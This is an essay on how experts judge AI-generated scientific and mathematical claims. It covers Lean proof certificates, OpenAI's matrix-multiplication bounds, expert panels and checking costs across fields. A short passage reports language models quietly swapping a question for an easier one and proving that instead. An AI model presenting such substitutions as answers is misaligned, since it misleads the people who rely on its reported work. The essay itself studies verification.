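Most of the low ratings reflect what scientists thought of the ideas, and only a small part seems to reflect reluctance to use ideas from a machine. The study doesn't show whether the scientists were right about the ideas. Many of the models were also weak by the standards of late 2026, so the ratings provide little evidence about the best current systems.

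### Correct advice overruled

Experts with an AI system sometimes do worse than the system alone, which would not happen if they discounted only its bad work. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment by Awuah and colleagues on screening teachers in Ghana, where full automation outperformed human evaluators who had the AI's help. The evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and went back to grading in their own idiosyncratic ways.

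The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also ended up less accurate than the model alone, partly because they rejected many of its correct answers.

Experts are sometimes right to overrule a machine. In another study that Irlenbusch describes, people evaluating loans improved the results when they corrected bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information for questioning the advice. But the better the system, the stronger the objection has to be. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, an expert should overrule it only when her objection is at least 19 times as likely to arise for a wrong answer as for a right one. A feeling that a proof looks odd rarely meets that standard, but a counterexample does.

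More explanation may not persuade experts to accept correct AI work. Managers in one of the hiring studies were no more willing to accept an algorithm after learning how it weighed applicants' characteristics. Seeing their own errors did change their behaviour, so journals might do better to show referees how often they and the AI system have each been right. This is difficult in science because experts seldom learn whether the claims they rejected were correct.

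### A label covers every system

Hardy suspected Ramanujan of fraud until he had worked through some of the formulae. After that, Ramanujan's name counted in favour of each new formula. Experts can't easily treat the label "AI" the same way, because it covers every system from an old chatbot to the model behind the October proofs.

Suppose one claimant in ten is strong and right 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are right 10 per cent of the time. A claim from an unknown claimant then has an 18 per cent chance of being correct. If it proves correct, that person's next claim has a 50 per cent chance. After a second success, the chance rises to 82 per cent. But if each claim comes from a different system and the expert sees only the label "AI", the chance stays at 18 per cent, however often the strong systems succeed.

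When one AI system succeeds, people think better of others, so a famous proof may lead them to trust a weak model more than they should. A blunder by one system likewise lowers trust in others. A developer can help its system be judged on its own record by naming the model and version on every claim, but OpenAI didn't name the model that wrote the October manuscripts.

### Claims that contradict a consensus

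None of the experiments above asked experts to judge a correct AI claim that contradicted their field's accepted view. The closest evidence comes from Bao and colleagues, who found that scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, rating them as less novel but more likely to be true. These scientists had usually investigated their own hypotheses, so similar ideas may have been more likely to be true. Perceived likelihood also affected their willingness to adopt an idea about two and a half times as much as perceived novelty did. An idea that seems both very new and unlikely, as continental drift did to American geologists, would therefore do badly whoever proposed it.

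An AI system may have an extra disadvantage, because showing experts its reasoning could make them less likely to accept a correct claim. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues in which people classified film reviews with help from a program that highlighted the words it had relied on or showed how confident it was. This information could reduce people's trust when the program's logic looked unintuitive to them. Experts could react the same way to a superhuman system, which will sometimes reason in ways that look unintuitive to them.

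A direct test would need surprising results that experts hadn't yet seen, some correct and some subtly wrong. Researchers could attribute each result at random to an AI system or to a colleague, and do the same with unsurprising results for comparison. They would need the wrong results to tell whether an AI label makes experts check more carefully or just reject more results, correct or not.

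## Claims that can be checked without trusting the claimant

When the evidence for a claim doesn't depend on its source, experts have little reason to discount the claim because it is labeled "AI". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case so far. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. The next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified every step.

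Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival proof without AI and shared the 900-page draft with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it after the programs had finished checking Alpöge's AI-assisted proof. Part of the delay was that Masullo hadn't finished writing, but most of it came from the format, because people had to check his proof by reading it.

### What Lean checks

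A Lean proof consists of definitions, a statement of the theorem, and an argument broken into steps small enough for a program to follow. A small piece of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, the definitions and a few basic axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how well it reads. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

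Writing Lean used to be slow, specialised work. By September 2026 mathematicians could have an AI do it, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that Anthropic had just formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and "hardly caused a stir". Researchers were using Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people could follow. Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean hadn't verified it yet.

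*Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes people's remaining task as checking that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. This can be harder than it sounds. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero. Someone who copies a conjecture about 1/x into Lean and forgets to exclude x = 0 may get a "counterexample" at zero. Lean's kernel will accept it because the formal statement is false, but it doesn't refute the original conjecture.

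AI systems can make this kind of mistake while looking for a proof. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a question as an easier one and prove the easier version without showing the two are equivalent. The 50 Erdős answers that were technically correct but missed the point had a similar fault.

A proof can also depend on extra assumptions. An author can declare a difficult step to be an axiom, and the kernel will then accept everything that follows from it. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so finding an extra one takes a minute, though deciding whether it is acceptable can take an expert much longer. Rute (2025), advising people who use AI to write Lean proofs, didn't rule out added axioms entirely but treated them as a problem. He also noted that many of these AI-written proofs didn't compile.

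A certificate also applies only to the formal proof, which may differ from the paper published with it. In September OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with a written proof and a Lean version. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the two didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true are reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

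### Refusing to read the code

Asaf Karagila wouldn't read the Lean proof about the Partition Principle, and he also says he doesn't trust Lean code from AI. Some of his readers thought his refusal was reason enough to disregard everything else he said about the result.

The problems above make such distrust reasonable. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean can't easily tell whether the definitions are right, and an AI system may have written both the definitions and the proof. If the mathematician asks the same system to explain its definitions, they have to trust its explanation, and the certificate was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

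The reply is that nobody needs to trust the AI's code as a whole. If the proof is wrong, Lean's kernel rejects it, so a sceptic can skip millions of lines and read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms. This reply is convincing for the October result on the zeta function, whose statement takes nine lines and relies on a standard definition. It is less convincing when the AI had to build new definitions for a subject that Lean's library doesn't yet cover, because an expert has to check all of those as well. Karagila's field has many specialists who could read the definitions and report what they mean, and that would be a better response than asking him to trust the code.

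### Matrix multiplication, from above

Matrix multiplication shows what both kinds of check can do. An n-by-n matrix is a square grid of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two of them takes about n³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that methods can match or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, since the answer has n² entries.

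Experts had been wrong about ω before. For centuries people assumed it was 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). His method showed that ω was below 2.81, and by 2026 later work had lowered the upper bound to 2.371177. At that time most experts expected ω to be 2, according to IFLScience's *Chasing perfection in a long standing theoretical computing riddle*.

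In October OpenAI's model proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that the proof is 13 pages long and shows that fast methods exist without constructing one. The proof came with a Lean version, which defines ω by counting the steps of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, while other papers define it by the number of simple pieces needed to build up the multiplication. Specialists know that the definitions agree, but a reader from another field would have to learn this before trusting the Lean version.

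Outsiders soon had proofs of their own. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, gave a simpler version on 9 November, with their own Lean proof, and listed seven other papers that had already simplified or extended the result. Their argument starts from polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each costs about 2a − 1 multiplications, far fewer than the a² of the school method. They define a measure of how much matrix multiplication one can extract from such a problem, and show that for polynomials of this length it is at least a^(4/3). The measure also can't exceed a limit set by the cost, so

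a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω)

This has to hold however large a is, so 4/3 can't be greater than 3/ω, which means that ω is at most 9/4.

Their central principle is powerful even in a much simpler case. Applied to an object that Strassen studied in 1987, it gives, for every whole number n,

ω ≤ 3 log(n + 1) ÷ log(2n)

With n = 3, the right-hand side is about 2.321, which already beats the record from before October. An expert who doubted that a machine could have improved on decades of work could work through this case in an afternoon.

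Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, filled the other gap on 30 October by constructing the method explicitly. The main trick recovers c + 2 polynomial products from only c multiplications, by arranging for most of the intermediate terms to cancel and hiding one more product in the space they leave. Repeating it gives methods with any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

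This is about 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The methods are useless in practice because they help only with impossibly large matrices.

Unlike a certificate, these papers explained the idea and extended it to every number system. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) also proved that the idea's ingredients can't bring ω below 9/4. By November, specialists no longer had to rely on Lean or OpenAI's word for the upper bound.

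### Matrix multiplication, from below

On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. The proof concerns a different task, checking whether a list contains repeats, which a network can do by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. The model's proof shows that if ω were below 9/4, many such networks could be compressed into one, and repeated compression would make them smaller than the task allows.

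Readers first had to find out what Lean had checked. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian report from the next day, said the formal version covered only methods that never divide. Kasanmascheff's later *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* says it covers the exponent even when division is allowed. In an outside audit, three proof checkers accepted the version without division.

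The paper also claims that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications and divisions, but this bound has no formal proof. For four-by-four matrices it gives a minimum of 12, while the best known method for complex numbers uses 48. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) uses OpenAI's bound but states it as an assumption. Other researchers could do the same when they rely on an unchecked part of an AI system's paper.

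The two halves of the result would probably have fared differently without Lean. The upper bound would have succeeded anyway, perhaps after a slower start, because it moved ω in the direction experts expected and people could rebuild its short proof within weeks.

The lower bound had much less in its favour. It contradicted the expected answer, and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University calls the text long and hard to follow. According to Kasanmascheff, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number 9/4 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. Two days after publication, a search found no published assessment of the proof by outside mathematicians. In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had also claimed a proof that ω is 2, the answer most experts wanted. The two proofs can't both be right, and without a certificate many specialists would have had more sympathy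 for Sun's conclusion.

Suppose specialists gave a paper like OpenAI's a 1 per cent chance of being correct. If a reader is nine times as likely to find a correct proof convincing as a wrong one, finding this one convincing would raise the chance to only about 8 per cent. Most people would stop there or never start reading. Now suppose a Lean certificate is 1,000 times as likely to accompany a correct claim as a wrong one. The certificate would raise the same 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining risk would be in the formal statement, and a few specialists could remove most of it by reading that statement. Since Lean accepts OpenAI's proof, Sun's construction must fail somewhere.

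### The theorem that nobody announced

The same paper showed that a certificate cannot establish which results matter. On the way to the lower bound, the model proved that the number of logic gates needed to check a list of n items for repeats grows faster than n. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)^a for some positive a, which is only slightly faster growth. But earlier bounds for comparable problems on general circuits had grown only in proportion to n, and Ryan Williams of MIT called the subject "almost a black hole for research" since the early 1970s.

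OpenAI hadn't presented this bound as a discovery. Williams and Zamir noticed it while reading the paper. Zamir thinks it may be more important than everything OpenAI's models had solved before, and that it makes it more likely that someone will eventually settle P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports his estimate that if the odds had been 1 per cent the day before, they might now be 5 per cent. The Lean formalisation doesn't fully cover the bound, so specialists still have to reconstruct it.

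Readers can therefore neglect part of a paper even when its main theorem is famous and formally checked. The more readily people accept a result because it has a certificate, the fewer will read the argument closely enough to find something like this.

### Panels that answered in weeks

Some results need to be checked by experts as well as by a program. On 26 October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page text private while five outside experts studied it, and they said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

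Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they also said that the earlier human work behind the proof hadn't received proper credit. A proof-checking kernel couldn't have sorted out the credit. OpenAI had asked its expert groups to do that, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

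Unless the five had the text before October, any of them who read all of it by the end of November averaged at least 33 pages a day. They probably relied on the computer to check the individual steps and spent their time on whether the definitions described the theory physicists mean. But while the text stayed private, everyone else had to trust the company and those five people, which gave up much of the advantage of having a formal proof.

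OpenAI handled another result of the same day more openly. Its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of studies rely on and which says that no method for solving a standard logic puzzle is much faster than trying nearly every answer. The company immediately published the proof along with a Lean version, which proves a slightly weaker bound on speed than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports. Anthropic announced its own disproof that day.

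Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis about 25 years ago, are helping to organise the independent review with Williams, a long-standing sceptic. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Paturi says he was surprised, and Impagliazzo says he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. Neither suggested that the result must be wrong. They had at least as much to lose as the geologists who rejected Wegener, but a machine-checked refutation is much harder to dispute than matching coastlines.

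Rival companies can also confirm each other's conclusions. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP differ, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the two proofs give different lower bounds on the work required. This suggests that neither system simply copied the other's argument, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one model.

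On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from quantum computers. The results came from an internal Claude model and had machine-checked proofs. One paper described a new attack, and the others supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group immediately published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group found that the attack doesn't break the main American standards, but expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems.

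Lean could verify that the attack works as the theorem states, but deciding whether a bank should change its plans required people who knew what banks use. Experts almost certainly needed to see the papers in advance to assess them that quickly, so the assessment shows what experts can do when a claimant gives them early access.

Geologists took about half a century to accept that continents move, and Semmelweis's colleagues had no accepted explanation for his results for almost two decades. Comparing the modern panels with these cases makes the panels look somewhat better than they should. Wegener's critics lacked the evidence from the ocean floor that later persuaded geologists, and no committee could have supplied it in 1912. The panels also judged results that a rich company had submitted to them, whereas most of the unformalised October manuscripts got no panel. And an outsider could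 also get a fast answer when a claim contained its own evidence, as Ramanujan did when Hardy replied within weeks.

### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. No program can check this claim as a whole, because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

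One claim is that the sequences exist. Anyone with access to the databases can look them up, so this claim requires hardly any trust. Another claim is that the system does something interesting, which only laboratory work can show. Its function was still unknown in early October. Its resemblance to CRISPR can help researchers choose experiments, but it doesn't establish what the system does, because related enzymes can do quite different jobs.

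The claim to novelty was the most contentious. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists couldn't see them.

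Outsiders can't determine from the enzymes alone whether the system found them unaided. They would also need the training records and a log of what staff told the agents, and Anthropic controls both. So even when later evidence will show whether a discovery is real, readers may have to take the claimant's word for how it was made. That matters for the next claim, because a system that found the enzymes unaided deserves more credit for its ability to search than one that people steered towards them.

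### Guessing which studies will replicate

Repeating an experiment is often so expensive that experts have to estimate whether it would give the same result. The SCORE project compared experts' predictions about published claims in the social and behavioural sciences with the results of repeating the studies. The experts were right about three-quarters of the time.

If experts were equally good at recognising findings that replicate and findings that don't, they would be three times as likely to predict replication for a finding that replicates as for one that doesn't. If half of all findings replicate, a favourable prediction raises a finding's chance of replicating from 50 to 75 per cent. If only 20 per cent replicate, as might happen if an AI system produced hypotheses in bulk, it raises the chance to only 43 per cent. These predictions are good enough for choosing which studies to repeat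 first, but far too weak to replace repeating them.

Predictions about AI claims could well be less accurate. The SCORE experts judged journal articles written by people, and could draw on their experience of what weak studies in their own field tend to look like. Weak work from a fluent AI system may show fewer of those signs.

### Checking costs from theorems to history

Fields differ in how much work it takes to find out that a claim is wrong. The useful measure, taken from the model in You et al., is the hours of checking divided by how far they settle the question. The times below are rough, and individual claims can fall well outside them.

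| Field | What a decisive check involves | Usual time | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program checks the steps and specialists read the statement | Hours to weeks | Accepting a claim that the formal statement doesn't express |
| Software | Tests, plus formal proofs for some parts | Days to months | Accepting a whole program because part of it is proved |
| Laboratory science | Another laboratory repeats the work | Months to years | Neglecting correct claims, especially implausible ones |
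| Long-term medicine | A trial follows patients until the outcome appears | Years to decades | Accepting treatments on early signs of success |
| History and social science | New sources, or a repeated study where that is possible | Years, sometimes never | Judging claims by how well they fit existing views |

Claims about software can be checked almost as well as claims in mathematics, but a program runs on other programs. *Who watches the watchers* describes tests of a file-compression library that its developers had verified in Lean. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger a memory error in the code that Lean uses to run programs, and every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had the bug. The part of the library that reads archives had another fault: it used the size recorded in a file without checking it. The memory error concerned reading data from files, so it gives little reason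 to doubt theorems checked in Lean. But someone who heard only that the library was "verified" would have thought it safer than it was.

Laboratories have to pay for an experiment before they know whether the claim was worth testing. A laboratory with money for ten experiments and 500 suggestions from an AI will leave 490 untested, whatever their merit. It will probably choose the ones its members find plausible, so correct but strange suggestions are the most likely to go untested. Starting with the parts of a claim that are cheap to check can help. For instance, if the sequences in a claimed enzyme system don't exist, the laboratory doesn't need to run the experiment.

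Some medical claims take years to test, however much computing is available. Finding out whether a pill taken at 50 prevents dementia at 80 takes up to 30 years. Doctors and regulators can use an earlier sign, such as a change in a blood test, but a treatment can improve the test result without helping the patient. If an AI system is good at finding drugs that improve the result, experts may accept many of them long before anyone learns which ones work. Requiring the full trial avoids this mistake, but it makes patients wait decades for the drugs that do work.

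Historians can't run a trial to test an explanation. An AI system might read an entire archive and conclude that a government fell because of a grain shortage, when historians believe it fell because of a lost war. Historians can quickly check whether the documents exist and whether the system quoted them correctly, but they can't rerun the year with more grain. Much of social science has the same problem, because even a result that replicates may have several possible explanations. Experts in these fields have to judge an interpretation by whether it seems right, so they are likely to accept a wrong one that suits their school of thought and reject a correct one that doesn't.

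AI systems tend to be strongest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, partly because developers can train them on answers that a program can grade. If a company published a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by its AI system, a historian who read about it might give the system more credit than it has earned on the causes of a revolution, where no program can check its judgment.
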